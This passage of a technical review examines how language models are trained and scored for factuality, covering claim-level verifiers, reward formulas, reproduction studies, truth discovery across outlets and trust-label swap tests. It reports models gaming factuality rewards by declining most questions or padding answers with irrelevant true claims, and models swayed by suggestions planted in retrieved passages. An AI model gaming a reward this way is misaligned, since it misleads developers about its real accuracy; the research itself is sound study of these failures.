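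| The Ballyroe footbridge opened in 1951 | The council page agrees | Supported |
| Ada Brennick taught at University College Dublin | Nothing either way | Not supported |

The last step is to compute the share of claims that the evidence supports, called precision:

precision = S / T = 5 / 7 = 71%

Here S is the number of supported claims and T the number of all claims.

The two unsupported claims lower the model's score equally, although the search results contradicted one and only failed to mention the other. Brennick may well have taught in Dublin. The formula also gives every claim equal weight, so a wrong birth year lowers the score as much as crediting her with somebody else's bridge. Min and colleagues list equal weight as an assumption. They also assume that nobody could dispute whether the evidence supports a claim, and that the evidence doesn't contradict itself. They define the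 score relative to a chosen body of evidence, such as Wikipedia, rather than as a measure of truth in general.

Precision takes no account of what an answer leaves out. "Ada Brennick was an Irish engineer" would score 100%.

### From FActScore to VeriScore

Min and colleagues developed FActScore in 2023 by asking three AI systems for biographies of 183 people who had Wikipedia pages. Freelancers split the biographies into facts and checked them against Wikipedia. ChatGPT scored 58%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, scored 71%. Those systems are long out of date. Checking by hand cost about $4 per biography, so checking the 6,500 that the team wanted to test afterwards would have cost $26,000.

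The team therefore built a program that finds passages in Wikipedia and asks a language model to judge each claim against them. Its overall score for a system had an error of less than 2%. A verifier can achieve that while misjudging many individual claims, if it wrongly accepts about as many as it wrongly rejects. This is good enough for ranking models, but a training reward depends on the verdicts for one answer at a time, where the mistakes may not cancel out. An open-source version, *OpenFActScore* (2025), uses the same design.

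*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) describes two tools from 2024 that extended the method beyond biographies. SAFE rewrites vague claims to stand alone and drops those irrelevant to the question. VeriScore's developers objected that this relevance check also removed many claims worth checking. VeriScore reads the neighbouring sentences when it extracts claims, keeps only claims that evidence could settle, and uses Google instead of Wikipedia. It gives full credit for a supported claim even if the claim is irrelevant to the question.

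### Two ways to turn verdicts into a reward

Most of these projects have the model write several answers to each question, and training favours those with above-average rewards. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, who work mainly at Meta, based their reward on VeriScore:

reward = S / (T + 1) + λ · log(1 + S) + μ · W

- **S / (T + 1)** is precision with 1 added to the denominator, which prevents division by zero when an answer contains no claims.
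- **log(1 + S)** rewards detail. The logarithm makes each further supported claim worth less than the one before.
- **W** is 1 if another language model prefers the answer to one from the original, untrained model, and 0 otherwise. It is there to keep answers relevant.
- **λ and μ** set how much detail and relevance count.

An answer in the wrong format gets −1. With λ = 0.01 and μ = 0.1, one of the settings the team tried, the Brennick biography scores 0.625 for precision, 0.018 for detail and perhaps 0.1 for relevance. Dropping one of the unsupported claims would raise the precision score to 0.71, while adding another supported claim would raise it only to 0.67. The reward therefore gives the model a stronger incentive to cut doubtful claims than to find good ones.

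The original VeriScore took about two minutes per answer, far too slow for training. Running its steps in parallel on 32 graphics processors cut this to under five seconds.

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, do without atomic claims. Their binary retrieval-augmented reward has two values:

reward = 1 if the verifier finds no contradiction between the answer and the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise

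Before training, the researchers collect up to ten web pages for each question. During training, a program picks the eight passages from these pages that best match the model's answer, and a verifier checks the whole answer against them. Because the verifier does this in a single pass, training runs two to four times faster than with VeriScore.

The Brennick biography gets 0 because the birth year is wrong. With the year corrected it gets 1, since nothing contradicts the claim about Dublin. "I don't know" also gets 1. The training objective also penalises the model for drifting too far from its original behaviour, which discourages it from answering "I don't know" to everything.

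The binary reward only partly fits the argument for claim ratings. It checks what the answer states without relying on a publisher, but it gives the whole answer a single score, so the model has to learn from many examples which statement was wrong.

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares answers with a checklist of facts prepared in advance, and adds reward terms for quality, format and length. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) also checks the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Its reward gives equal weight to the correctness of the final answer and the average factuality of the reasoning steps.

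### What the two teams reported

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on the most precise of ten answers to each of about 3,000 questions. They then trained it with their reward on about 4,000 more questions. They tested several versions of the reward on six sets of questions that call for long answers. The last column of the table shows how often a judge model preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's.

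| Terms in the reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |

The version with the highest precision gave the least popular answers, because the model padded them with true but largely irrelevant statements. The team used precision and relevance for its main model and left out the detail term. The share of that model's claims that were supported rose by 23 percentage points, and its answers became slightly more popular.

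These are large gains, but the team used VeriScore both to compute the reward and to measure the result. Using different language models inside the tool for training and testing partly protects against this problem. The team did not have people check the answers, because of the cost.

Chen, Asai and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models and compared their binary reward with several alternatives, including a VeriScore reward. They also ran ten tests of other skills, covering instruction following, knowledge, reasoning and coding. The results for the 8-billion-parameter model were as follows.

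| Training | Wrong claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | Chat quality (AlpacaEval) | Average of ten skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| Fine-tuning on the most factual answers | 60.9% | 60.2% | 55.7 | 61.2 |
| VeriScore reward | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| Binary reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

In biographies, the binary reward cut the number of claims per answer from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct ones barely changed (8.8 before, 8.6 after). On short questions, the model learned to say that it didn't know. It declined 55% of the questions in PopQA, a test about little-known people and things, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 22% to 40%. It had learned almost no new facts. When the researchers made it guess, it got 20.6% of all the questions right, compared with 20.2% before training.

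The team stopped training whenever a model lost more than 10% on any of the skills tests, which partly guarantees the finding that other skills survived. Its VeriScore reward also seems to have lacked the relevance term. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had found that answers became less popular without that term, so the fall in chat quality from 54.7 to 42.2 may be due more to the missing term than to rating claims one by one.

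### A rerun with less to show

In May 2026, *Only Say What You Know* tested both rewards on five models. The table gives average precision, measured with VeriScore, over five sets of questions.

| Model | Untrained | VeriScore reward | Binary reward | The paper's own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 55.1% | 55.5% | 54.9% | 64.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.2% | 60.3% | 62.7% | 70.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.7% | 64.9% | 63.8% | 72.5% |
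| Llama-3.2-3B | 56.4% | 54.4% | 54.6% | 65.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.9% | 63.0% | 62.6% | 70.4% |

Neither reward raised precision by more than 2.5 points on any model. The paper's headline measure makes the rewards look better, because it combines precision with recall:

recall = min(S / K, 1)

K is the number of supported claims that a good answer should contain. The researchers set it to the median across models. The combined score, F1, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. If K is 20, the Brennick biography has a recall of 25% and an F1 of 37%.

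On Llama-3.1-8B, F1 rose from 61.5 to about 68 with either reward. The whole gain came from recall, which went up by 13 points. The model made more correct claims and more incorrect ones, in the same proportion as before.

The paper's own method also uses claim ratings, but to prepare training examples rather than as a reward. VeriScore checks the claims in each step of a model's reasoning and labels the step reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 then rewrites the final answer using only the reliable steps, and the model trains on the labelled reasoning and the rewritten answer. After training, the model labels its own reasoning as it goes, without a search, and leaves doubtful material out of its answer. On Qwen3-8B, this raised precision by nearly 11 points and lowered recall by 6.

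The team ran the competing methods itself and had an interest in its own doing best. VeriScore again supplied both the labels and the test. Still, the results suggest that claim ratings can improve a model even where these two rewards do not.

### The reproduction study of October 2026

Amatya and colleagues, who had no method of their own in the comparison, reran five methods for making models more factual, first in each method's original set-up and then under common conditions. None of the methods reproduced in full. Three of them rate the claims in long answers: FLAME, FactAlign and the VeriScore-based reward of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, which Amatya and colleagues call FactGRPO. The other two, KnowRL and FAITH, mainly rate short answers for which the correct answer is known.

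FactGRPO's precision on biographies rose from 35.8% to 36.9%, whereas the original paper reported a rise from 25.9% to 47.1%. On Alpaca-Fact, a set of everyday requests for information, precision rose by 2.8 points, from 61.9% to 64.7%, compared with a published gain of 19.5 points. These gains are roughly a tenth of the published ones. Supported claims per answer fell from 12.1 to 10.9 on biographies and from 20.0 to 18.1 on Alpaca-Fact, whereas the original paper reported increases on both.

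The rerun was much smaller than the original, however. It ran for 400 training steps, 11% of the original number, and trained a small add-on to the model instead of all its parameters. Before testing, the team predicted that the gain would fall far short of the published one. The average reward hardly changed during training, which suggests that the model had not yet learned much. Amatya and colleagues accept that their result shows the effect of about a tenth of the training and does not refute the method. Their first run also left out the relevance term by mistake, but a second run that included it gave much the same results.

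FLAME trains a model on pairs of its own answers ranked by precision. In a rerun, this made biographies more factual, but the advantage over ordinary training was 2.6 points, compared with 5.6 in the original paper. The original paper also reported no loss of helpfulness, but in the rerun a judge preferred FLAME's answers to those of an ordinarily trained model only 38% of the time, compared with the published 51%. The team that did the rerun had to substitute for unreleased components and use a newer judge, so it could not determine why the results differed.

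FactAlign labels whole answers and single sentences as good or bad. The model its developers released scored 2.7 points higher on F1 than the model it was trained from, and made 19% fewer unsupported claims. When Amatya and colleagues trained their own FactAlign model without the general-purpose examples used in the original training, its F1 fell by 2.6 points. They conclude that the gain depends on those examples as well as on the ratings.

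KnowRL's released model scored 5.7% on 500 short factual questions, up from 2.0% before training, in line with the published rise from 1.9% to 4.6%. But that score excludes questions the model declines to answer. After training, the share it declined rose from 10% to 93%, and the number it answered correctly fell from nine to two.

FAITH first estimates whether the model knows the answer to a question, then adjusts the reward accordingly. The reinforcement learning stage improved precision by 0.3 points on average, compared with 1.2 points in the most comparable published result. The method is supposed to teach a model to decline questions, but the team's version never declined one.

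To compare the methods, the team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each one and tested the resulting models on four sets of questions. The table shows the results for two of those sets.

| Method | Claims per biography | Precision on biographies | Accuracy on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.6 | 35.1% | 41.6% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 33.8% | 42.4% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 34.3% | 43.5% |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 34.2% | 23.1% |
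| KnowRL | 29.8 | 28.1% | 40.3% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 37.4% | 17.0% |

FAITH has the highest precision only because its biographies are about three words long. FactGRPO made a small but significant gain in F1 for biographies after irrelevant claims were removed, rising by 0.017 on a scale from 0 to 1. No other result was a real improvement over the untrained model.

The reward did not cause the fall in FactGRPO's accuracy on TruthfulQA, so the fall is not evidence against rating claims. The model already scored 23.6% after fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning began. The same holds for FAITH. In general, the stage that used the ratings as a reward or ranking had little effect, changing precision and F1 on long answers by less than three points.

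These results come from one model of modest size, with one training run per method and a reduced budget, so they are only weak evidence that claim ratings cannot improve a model. Together with the May 2026 results, they are stronger evidence that the published gains are hard to reproduce. Two independent teams have now trained Llama-3.1-8B with a VeriScore-based reward, and neither saw average precision rise by more than about two points, compared with a rise of 23 points in the original paper.

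### How often verifiers agree with people

A claim rating used in training is only as accurate as the verifier that produces it. Two members of Amatya's team independently labelled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Both thought that 24 were not claims. Where the two annotators agreed, VeriScore's verdict matched theirs 84% of the time. The annotators agreed with each other on 78% of claims, so part of the disagreement comes from claims that people also find hard to judge.

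VeriScore was wrong more often when it rejected a claim than when it accepted one. The annotators agreed with 97% of its acceptances but only 65% of its rejections. If those rates held everywhere, an answer that VeriScore scored at 35% would have support for about 57% of its claims. That figure is rough, since the audit did not use a typical mix of claims. In training, wrong rejections would penalise a model for correct statements, probably most often those whose evidence is hard to find or read.

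Three other studies from 2026 compared automated ratings of claims with human ratings. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* had two graduate students label 200 claims from the FActScore data and compared their labels with those of gpt-5-nano, a small OpenAI model. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* tested VeriScore on scientific claims, with annotators who had at least a bachelor's degree in the field. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* tested larger models, including Gemini-3 Flash and GPT-5.2, on about 100 claims from each of two annotators.

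| Study | Verifier | Agreement with people | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amatya and colleagues | VeriScore | 84% | 78% |
| *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* | gpt-5-nano | 77% | 73% |
| *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* | VeriScore | 69% | – |
| *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, first annotator | Three large models | 80% to 90% | 88% |

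The closest match between model and human ratings was with the second annotator in the study of multimodal search. Gemini-3 Flash missed none of the 46 claims that this annotator found unsupported, GPT-5.2 missed one, and both raised few false alarms. GPT-5.2 was stricter than the first annotator, rejecting 12 claims that the annotator accepted. Some of the spread between studies may therefore come from differences in how strictly people judge borderline cases.

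The 69% for scientific claims overstates the agreement, because some of it would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.27 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.65 in Amatya's audit. Even 0.27 may be too high, because the annotators relied mainly on the search results that VeriScore had found.

Amatya's annotators also had to judge only from the evidence in front of them, without using their own knowledge. The 84% agreement therefore means that VeriScore usually reads evidence as a person would, which tests faithfulness to the evidence rather than truth. When the team checked the same biographies against Wikipedia instead of the web, precision fell by about 20 points for every method that wrote long answers, more than any training method changed it.

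Some kinds of claim are hard to judge even when the evidence is available. *Peerify* (2026) tests whether verifiers can judge statements that reviewers make about scientific papers. On 300 human-labelled claims, no verifier scored above 0.38, where 1 is perfect. More than a third of those claims were "partially supported", the middle category that Min and colleagues had hoped to avoid by splitting text into atomic claims.

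Developers can also train the verifier itself. *Veri-R1* does this with reinforcement learning, on claims for which people have already recorded the right verdict and the evidence for it:

reward = verdict × validity + evidence + format

A correct verdict earns 2 points. Validity multiplies those points by 1 if the model found all the evidence needed to support or refute the claim, by 0.5 if it found more than half, and otherwise by 0, so a lucky guess earns nothing. The evidence term adds between 0 and 1 point, depending on how closely the model's chosen evidence matches the recorded evidence, and correct formatting adds 1 point. Training raised the accuracy of verdicts by up to 22 percentage points. But the researchers had first removed the roughly 30% of claims on which GPT-4o disagreed with the recorded verdict or evidence, so they trained and tested the verifier only on claims that GPT-4o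 had already judged correctly.

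## The case for combining the two

Suppose fact-checkers examine 200 statements from one newspaper and find that 190 are true. From these ratings, they can estimate that the next statement the paper prints has roughly a 95% chance of being true, even though nobody has checked it. A third view of how to supervise a model holds that a source rating should summarize how a publisher's past claims turned out and serve as a prior for its next one. A prior is the probability you give a claim before you look at any evidence about that specific claim.

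The combined approach uses claim ratings to help score each source, then applies that score to the claims that nobody has time to check. Published source scores are not quite suited to this. NewsGuard gives some of its points for transparency, so a newspaper with 95 points is not necessarily right 95% of the time. Few publishers also have anywhere near 200 checked statements to base a score on.

### Estimating truth and reliability together

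One way round the shortage of checked claims is to do without them. An outlet is reliable if its claims are true, and a claim is probably true if reliable outlets make it. Nobody knows either at the start, so an algorithm assumes a value for one, uses it to calculate the other, and repeats until the numbers settle. Computer scientists call this truth discovery. TruthFinder, which Xiaoxin Yin, Jiawei Han and Philip Yu presented in 2007, was an early example. At Google, Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge-Based Trust*, applied the idea to two billion web pages. A simple version works like this:

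1. Give every outlet the same accuracy, such as 0.8.
2. Turn each accuracy A into a weight, n × A / (1 − A), where n is the number of wrong answers an outlet could have given.
3. Multiply the weights of the outlets that give the same answer to get that answer's score. An answer that no outlet gives scores 1. The probability of an answer is its score divided by the total for all possible answers.
4. Set each outlet's accuracy to the average probability of its answers, and return to step 2.

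Here is what three invented outlets report about an invented hospital.

| | Herald | Post | Echo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year it opened | 1998 | 1998 | 1989 |
| Beds | 420 | 420 | 240 |
| Architect | Lund | Moss | Lund |
| Cost | £60m | £80m | £95m |

Assume each question has five possible wrong answers. In the first round, every outlet has a weight of 5 × 0.8 / 0.2 = 20. Two outlets give 1998, so it scores 20 × 20 = 400, while 1989 scores 20 and the four remaining possibilities score 1 each. The probability of 1998 is 400 / 424 = 0.94. The same calculation gives 0.94 for 420 beds and for Lund. The three costs each have a probability of 20 / 63 = 0.32.

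The Herald's new accuracy is the average of 0.94, 0.94, 0.94 and 0.32, which is 0.79. The Post falls to 0.56 and the Echo to 0.34. In the second round their weights are 18.5, 6.4 and 2.6, and the tie over the cost breaks.

| | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herald's accuracy | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Post's accuracy | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Echo's accuracy | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
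| Probability that the cost was £60m | – | 0.32 | 0.61 |

Nobody has checked any of these claims. The Herald's cost figure gains credibility only because another outlet agreed with the Herald on each of the other three points.

### When outlets copy each other

Now suppose that two more sites reprint the Echo's article. Three outlets then support 1989, which scores 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000, against 400 for 1998. After one round, the Echo and its copies have an accuracy of 0.97, the Herald 0.27 and the Post 0.02. A second round raises the Echo's accuracy almost to 1. The Post's weight has fallen below 1, so its support now lowers a claim's score.

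Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, describe the same failure with five sources that list the employers of five researchers. Two of the sources copy a third, so a majority vote gets the employer wrong for three of the five researchers. Weighting the votes by each source's estimated accuracy makes this worse, because the copied source and one of its copies look the most accurate.

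They address this by looking for shared mistakes. Independent outlets often agree on the true answer because there is only one, but they rarely make the same error. Suppose two outlets are each wrong 20% of the time, again with five possible wrong answers. If they work independently, they agree on the true answer with probability 0.64 and on a false one with probability 0.008. If one copies the other four times in five, those probabilities rise to 0.77 and 0.16. A shared true answer is therefore very weak evidence of copying, while each shared error is about 20 times likelier if one outlet copies the other. Using this method requires estimating which answers are errors, so the algorithm repeatedly estimates copying along with everything else.

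*A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) points out that the method has little evidence to use when sites copy a good source. This is common in news. Hundreds of sites may reprint an Associated Press report, so when the agency makes a mistake, the mistake appears to have hundreds of confirmations. Mistakes that many outlets make independently, such as reporting a number of cases as a number of patients, cause similar trouble, because the formula assumes that outlets spread their errors evenly over the possible wrong answers.

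### Knowledge-Based Trust

Google's system, which had no language model in the modern sense, used 16 programs to extract 2.8 billion facts from web pages, in a form like (Barack Obama, nationality, USA). The programs misread pages more often than the pages were wrong, so a simple calculation would have counted the programs' errors against the sites. Dong and colleagues therefore treated whether a page had really made a statement as another unknown in the model. A developer who builds source ratings from automatically extracted claims today would face the same problem.

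The team scored 119 million pages and 5.6 million sites. To test the scores, the researchers examined ten facts by hand from each of 100 sites that scored above 0.9. They judged 85 of the sites trustworthy. Most of the others failed because their facts were trivial, such as a Hindi film site listing the language of each film as Hindi. Only 20 of the 85 had a high PageRank, Google's measure of how much other pages link to a page. Of 15 popular celebrity gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% for PageRank, but all were in the bottom half for accuracy. So the scores were not measuring popularity, although the researchers did no similar hand check of ordinary sites with low scores.

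The best argument for combining the two ratings comes from how the team set the calculation's starting values. When every site began at 0.8, the average squared error of the estimated probabilities was 0.105. When the team set the starting values with facts from Freebase, a large public database, the error fell to 0.054. Freebase also supplied much of the answer key, so the true gain may be smaller. Some outside knowledge of which claims are true would also have helped in the hospital example. A fact-checker who looked up the opening year would at least have shown that the Echo and its copies were wrong about it.

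The system could also score part of a site, such as the birth dates it gives, and score the whole site instead when that part had fewer than five facts. This partly answers the complaint that one score treats everything a publisher prints as equally good. The team had not solved the problem of detecting copies across billions of pages.

### From checked pages to a domain's score

Science Feedback, a fact-checking organisation, starts from pages that people have checked. Science Feedback's *Consensus Credibility Scores* cover 24,118 domains and draw on dozens of existing lists. Some of these lists rate single pages, and Science Feedback turns them into domain scores in four steps:

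1. Each page that carries misinformation earns its domain a penalty, and each credible page earns it a reward.
2. Science Feedback divides the domain's total by its number of monthly visitors, because popular sites attract more scrutiny.
3. It converts the result to a scale from 0 to 1.
4. It averages this score with those from other raters of the same domain.

A site with 20 penalties and 10 million visitors has 2 penalties per million visitors, while one with 2 penalties and 100,000 visitors has 20 per million, a rate ten times worse before the conversion. Dividing by visitors is fair if fact-checkers look at sites in proportion to their audience. It still doesn't give an accuracy rate, which would require knowing how many statements the site published and how many of them were true. The division favors a site that publishes little but has millions of readers. Fact-checkers also tend to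 pick pages they already suspect, so the tally is weaker evidence about an ordinary page on the same site.

Other lists in the collection rate whole domains. Every site blacklisted by bufale.net, an Italian debunking site, gets 0. Science Feedback gives 1 to all 892 university domains from a world ranking because it assumes that leading universities publish credible information. A score of 1 does no harm as a rough guide, but it would be a mistake to use it as a prior. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015) show in *Data Fusion* that a source with an accuracy of 1 gets infinite weight, so no amount of ordinary evidence could outweigh it.

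Science Feedback suggests that future versions might give less weight to raters who are usually far from the consensus. This would apply truth discovery to raters instead of outlets. Raters who borrow from one another, as Iffy does from MBFC, would then look more reliable than they are, just as outlets that copy one another do.

### What a prior adds to a verifier

Suppose a verifier flags 80% of false claims and mistakenly flags 5% of true ones. A developer runs it on 1,000 claims from an outlet that is right 95% of the time and 1,000 from an outlet that is right 60% of the time.

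| | Right 95% of the time | Right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| True claims flagged | 47.5 of 950 | 30 of 600 |
| False claims flagged | 40 of 50 | 320 of 400 |
| Chance that a flagged claim is true | 47.5 / 87.5 = 0.54 | 30 / 350 = 0.09 |
| Chance that an unflagged claim is true | 902.5 / 912.5 = 0.99 | 570 / 650 = 0.88 |

Even with the same verifier, how likely a flagged sentence is to be false depends heavily on which outlet published it. A developer who deleted every flagged sentence would remove more true sentences than false ones from the better outlet. Almost one in eight of the remaining sentences from the other outlet would be false.

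In this example, a flagged claim is more likely false than true only if its outlet's claims are true less than about 94% of the time. That threshold depends on the verifier. A verifier that caught 95% of false claims and flagged only 1% of true ones would lower the chance that a flagged claim is true to 0.17 for the better outlet and 0.02 for the worse, so the prior matters less as verifiers improve. The calculation also assumes that the verifier's error rates are the same for both outlets and that the outlets' reputations don't affect its verdicts. If its search already favours trusted sites, the developer counts reputation twice.

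### Giving the label to the model

A developer can do this arithmetic outside the language model and use the result to weight a training text or a reward. Many systems instead attach a trust label to each piece of evidence and leave the model to combine the two. Ruotong Pan and colleagues called this credibility-aware generation in *Not All Contexts Are Equal* (2024), where they tried to teach models to rely less on passages marked as unreliable. *CrEst* (2025) reports that hand-assigned labels improved results significantly. Its own method instead estimates each document's credibility from how closely the document agrees with the others in the prompt. This is truth discovery on a small scale, and several copies of one bad article could presumably mislead it as the Echo's copies did.

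Newer attempts to add a source signal have had mixed results. *ConflictScore* (2026) checks each claim in an answer separately against each retrieved document. In a preliminary test, a model also judged how trustworthy the documents were before rewriting its answers. The score of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, rose from 85.03 to 85.19 on TruthfulQA. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon found that their reliability weights made retrieval worse for some questions, and concluded that a source's score needs to be combined with a signal about the content.

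### Should a label affect the verdict?

*Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (Su, Yang and Zhang, 2026) proposes a stricter separation, in which the content of the evidence decides the verdict and the trust labels affect only how confident the model is and whether it asks for more evidence.

They give two reasons for keeping doubt about a source out of the verdict. First, the pipeline attaches the label, which may be wrong, out of date or altered by an attacker while the text stays the same. Second, the model already has two ways to express that doubt, so they think nothing is lost by leaving it out of the verdict. They accept that other rules are defensible. For instance, a system could decline to give a verdict when all its evidence comes from unreliable sources, which might suit an organisation that passes such cases to human fact-checkers.

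Their rule uses a label attached to the evidence, whereas the verifier example uses the track record of the outlet that made the claim. Both raise the question of whether a source's record should influence the verdict. Applied to the example, the rule gives both flagged claims the verdict REFUTES, with a confidence of 0.46 for the better outlet's claim and 0.91 for the worse outlet's. The first verdict is odd because the system rejects a claim that is more likely true than false.

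Requesting more evidence can make the rule work. Suppose a second verifier, with the same error rates as the first but independent of it, checks the better outlet's claim. If it also flags the claim, the chance that the claim is true falls from 0.54 to 0.07. If it doesn't, the chance rises to 0.85. Either result removes most of the doubt. The rule therefore loses little in a system that can search again and whose users read the reported confidence. It loses more in training, where a reward based on the verdict alone would penalise a model equally for repeating either claim.

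The rule is harder to defend when sources conflict. If one outlet is right 95% of the time and another 60%, and they give different answers of which exactly one is true, the better outlet has a 93% chance of being right. If nothing in the two texts favours either answer, a model that backs the better outlet would change its verdict when someone swapped the labels, which the rule forbids. The model would have to answer "not enough information" and ignore the outlets' accuracy, which is a good reason for choosing.

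### Swapping the labels

Su and colleagues built a test called TRUSTSWAP from 1,584 claims, most of them real-world claims with evidence from the web. Each piece of evidence comes with its domain and a trust label based mainly on MBFC's ratings and a hand-made list of about 150 domains. The model gives a verdict, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a yes or no on whether it needs more evidence. The researchers then change every HIGH label to LOW and vice versa, leave the texts and domains unchanged, and run the model again. They count a changed verdict only if the model was at least 70% confident in one of the two runs.

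They tested two sizes of Qwen3, an open model, before and after reinforcement learning, along with Veri-R1. Confidence moved in the intended direction in 49 of 50 comparisons, and so did requests for more evidence. Across all datasets and prompts, the swap also changed between 4% and 23% of the Qwen3 models' confident verdicts and between 16% and 50% of Veri-R1's. The table gives the results for the main dataset, where reversals are changes from SUPPORTS to REFUTES or vice versa.

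| Model | Verdicts changed | Reversals | Confidence when labels fell (points) | Confidence when labels rose (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 7.6% | 1.2% | −6.6 | +7.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained | 8.9% | 1.9% | −7.3 | +6.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.5% | 4.2% | −11.0 | +6.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 15.0% | 2.6% | −12.4 | +8.9 |
| Veri-R1 | 20.3% | 2.6% | −14.3 | +9.8 |

Most of the changes were to or from "not enough information". One claim was that ICE, the American immigration agency, had removed thousands of gang members, and the evidence was two figures from the agency's own site, 5,396 and 5,872. The trained 4B model's output supported the claim with 0.95 confidence when the labels were HIGH, but changed to "not enough information", with a request for more, when they were LOW. Su and colleagues count this as an error, but many people would call it sensible caution, and the weaker rule,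 which Su and colleagues also think defensible, would allow it.

Reversals are a more serious problem. For the trained 4B model, about three-quarters of them occurred when every labelled source had started as HIGH or MEDIUM and the swap lowered all the HIGH ones together. Su and colleagues argue that no weighting by reliability could justify this, since the texts still support the same verdict. This is nearly right, though a model that expected most claims to be false could fall back on that expectation once it had reason to doubt the evidence. Even then, a confident REFUTES would be a strange choice when "not enough information" was available.

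Stating the rule in the prompt did not help. It raised the share of changed verdicts in 14 of 15 comparisons, and from 8.9% to 20.0% for the trained 4B model on the main dataset. The prompt also told models to ask for more evidence before committing to a verdict if they had only low-trust sources, and nearly all the extra changes came from models doing so.

### What training did to the verdicts

Reinforcement learning raised the share of changed verdicts for the 8B model from 10.5% to 15.0%, though the reward did not depend on labels, only on the format, the correct verdict and the evidence cited. However, in the 311 training claims, every claim with a LOW source had the verdict REFUTES, and every claim with another verdict had only HIGH sources. A model could therefore earn reward by reading the label instead of the evidence, much as models in the implicit meta-learning work learned what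 a random tag stood for.

The 8B model may not have learned this shortcut. Learning to read LOW as REFUTES should have produced more reversals, but reversals fell from 4.2% to 2.6%. The whole increase came from switches to and from "not enough information", an answer the trained model also gave more often overall. The experiment does show that rewarding correct verdicts does not protect against reliance on labels. It is unknown how much the training would have raised that reliance if the claims had been better balanced.

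The proposed remedy, trust-swap augmentation, shows the model each training claim twice, once with the original labels and once with the labels swapped, and rewards the same verdict both times. This also breaks the link between LOW and REFUTES. In the 4B model, it reduced the share of changed verdicts in four of six settings, by 7% to 35% in relative terms. In the main setting, the share fell from 8.9% to 7.8%. Accuracy held up, and the model's confidence still responded to the labels. The method also helped on a test the model had not trained on, in which the researchers removed the labels.

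The remedy had no detectable effect at 8B (an estimated change of −0.36 points, 95% interval −2.21 to +1.33). Su and colleagues suggest that the larger model's training, which used a learning rate four times smaller, may have been too weak for the extra examples to matter, but they did not test this. The method did not reduce reversals, which are errors under both versions of the rule, at either size. Rewarding the model directly for letting its confidence follow the labels also had little effect on the share of changed verdicts.

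### Advice that is always wrong

Moving in the right direction is only part of what a prior requires, because the size of the move matters too. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, measured it with multiple-choice questions that have four options. They told the model that an independent predictor is correct with some stated probability, otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random, and has chosen, say, option D on this question. For a stated accuracy r, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of the suggested answer by

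3r / (1 − r)

If a source picks the right answer from four options 25% of the time, its suggestion should multiply the model's odds on that answer by 1, leaving them unchanged, because blind guessing is right just as often. If the source is right less than 25% of the time, the model should lower its odds on the suggested answer, and if the source is never right, the model should rule that answer out.

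The table shows how often two small models chose the suggested answer, averaged over 200 questions each. The second column shows what Bayes' rule would give on a question where the model starts at 50%.

| Stated accuracy | Bayes' rule | Qwen 3.5-2B | Gemma 4-E2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 50% | 49% | 49% |
| 0% | 0% | 79% | 73% |
| 5% | 14% | 84% | 71% |
| 25% | 50% | 85% | 72% |
| 95% | 98% | 94% | 75% |
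| 100% | 100% | 96% | 78% |

Both models moved towards advice that was labelled as always wrong in the prompt. They took some account of the stated accuracy, but far too little. Raising it from 5% to 95% should multiply the odds of the suggested answer by 361, but it multiplied them by about 4 for Qwen and 1.5 for Gemma. Mentioning an answer seems to have mattered more than who recommended it. Suggesting D with the words "My dog thinks the answer is" typically raised the odds of D about tenfold, and attributing the suggestion to a malicious actor still raised them by about half. The models could respond to a plain negative, since they moved away from an answer when told that a professor thought it was not the right one.

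When the suggestion appeared in a passage supposedly retrieved from the web, a professor's opinion multiplied Qwen's odds by about 39. Guo and colleagues added a warning that the passage was untrusted and that the model should not rely on it, which reduced the figure to between 5 and 6.

These models have about two billion parameters and are far weaker than the leading ones. Guo and colleagues chose them because the method needs up to 500 answers to each question. Larger models may weigh advice better, but a trust label is a vaguer instruction than "correct with probability 0%". Until someone shows that a model can turn such labels into roughly the right odds, a developer who has an accuracy rate for a source would do better to apply Bayes' rule in ordinary code and train the model on the result.

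## How well source ratings predict whether claims are true

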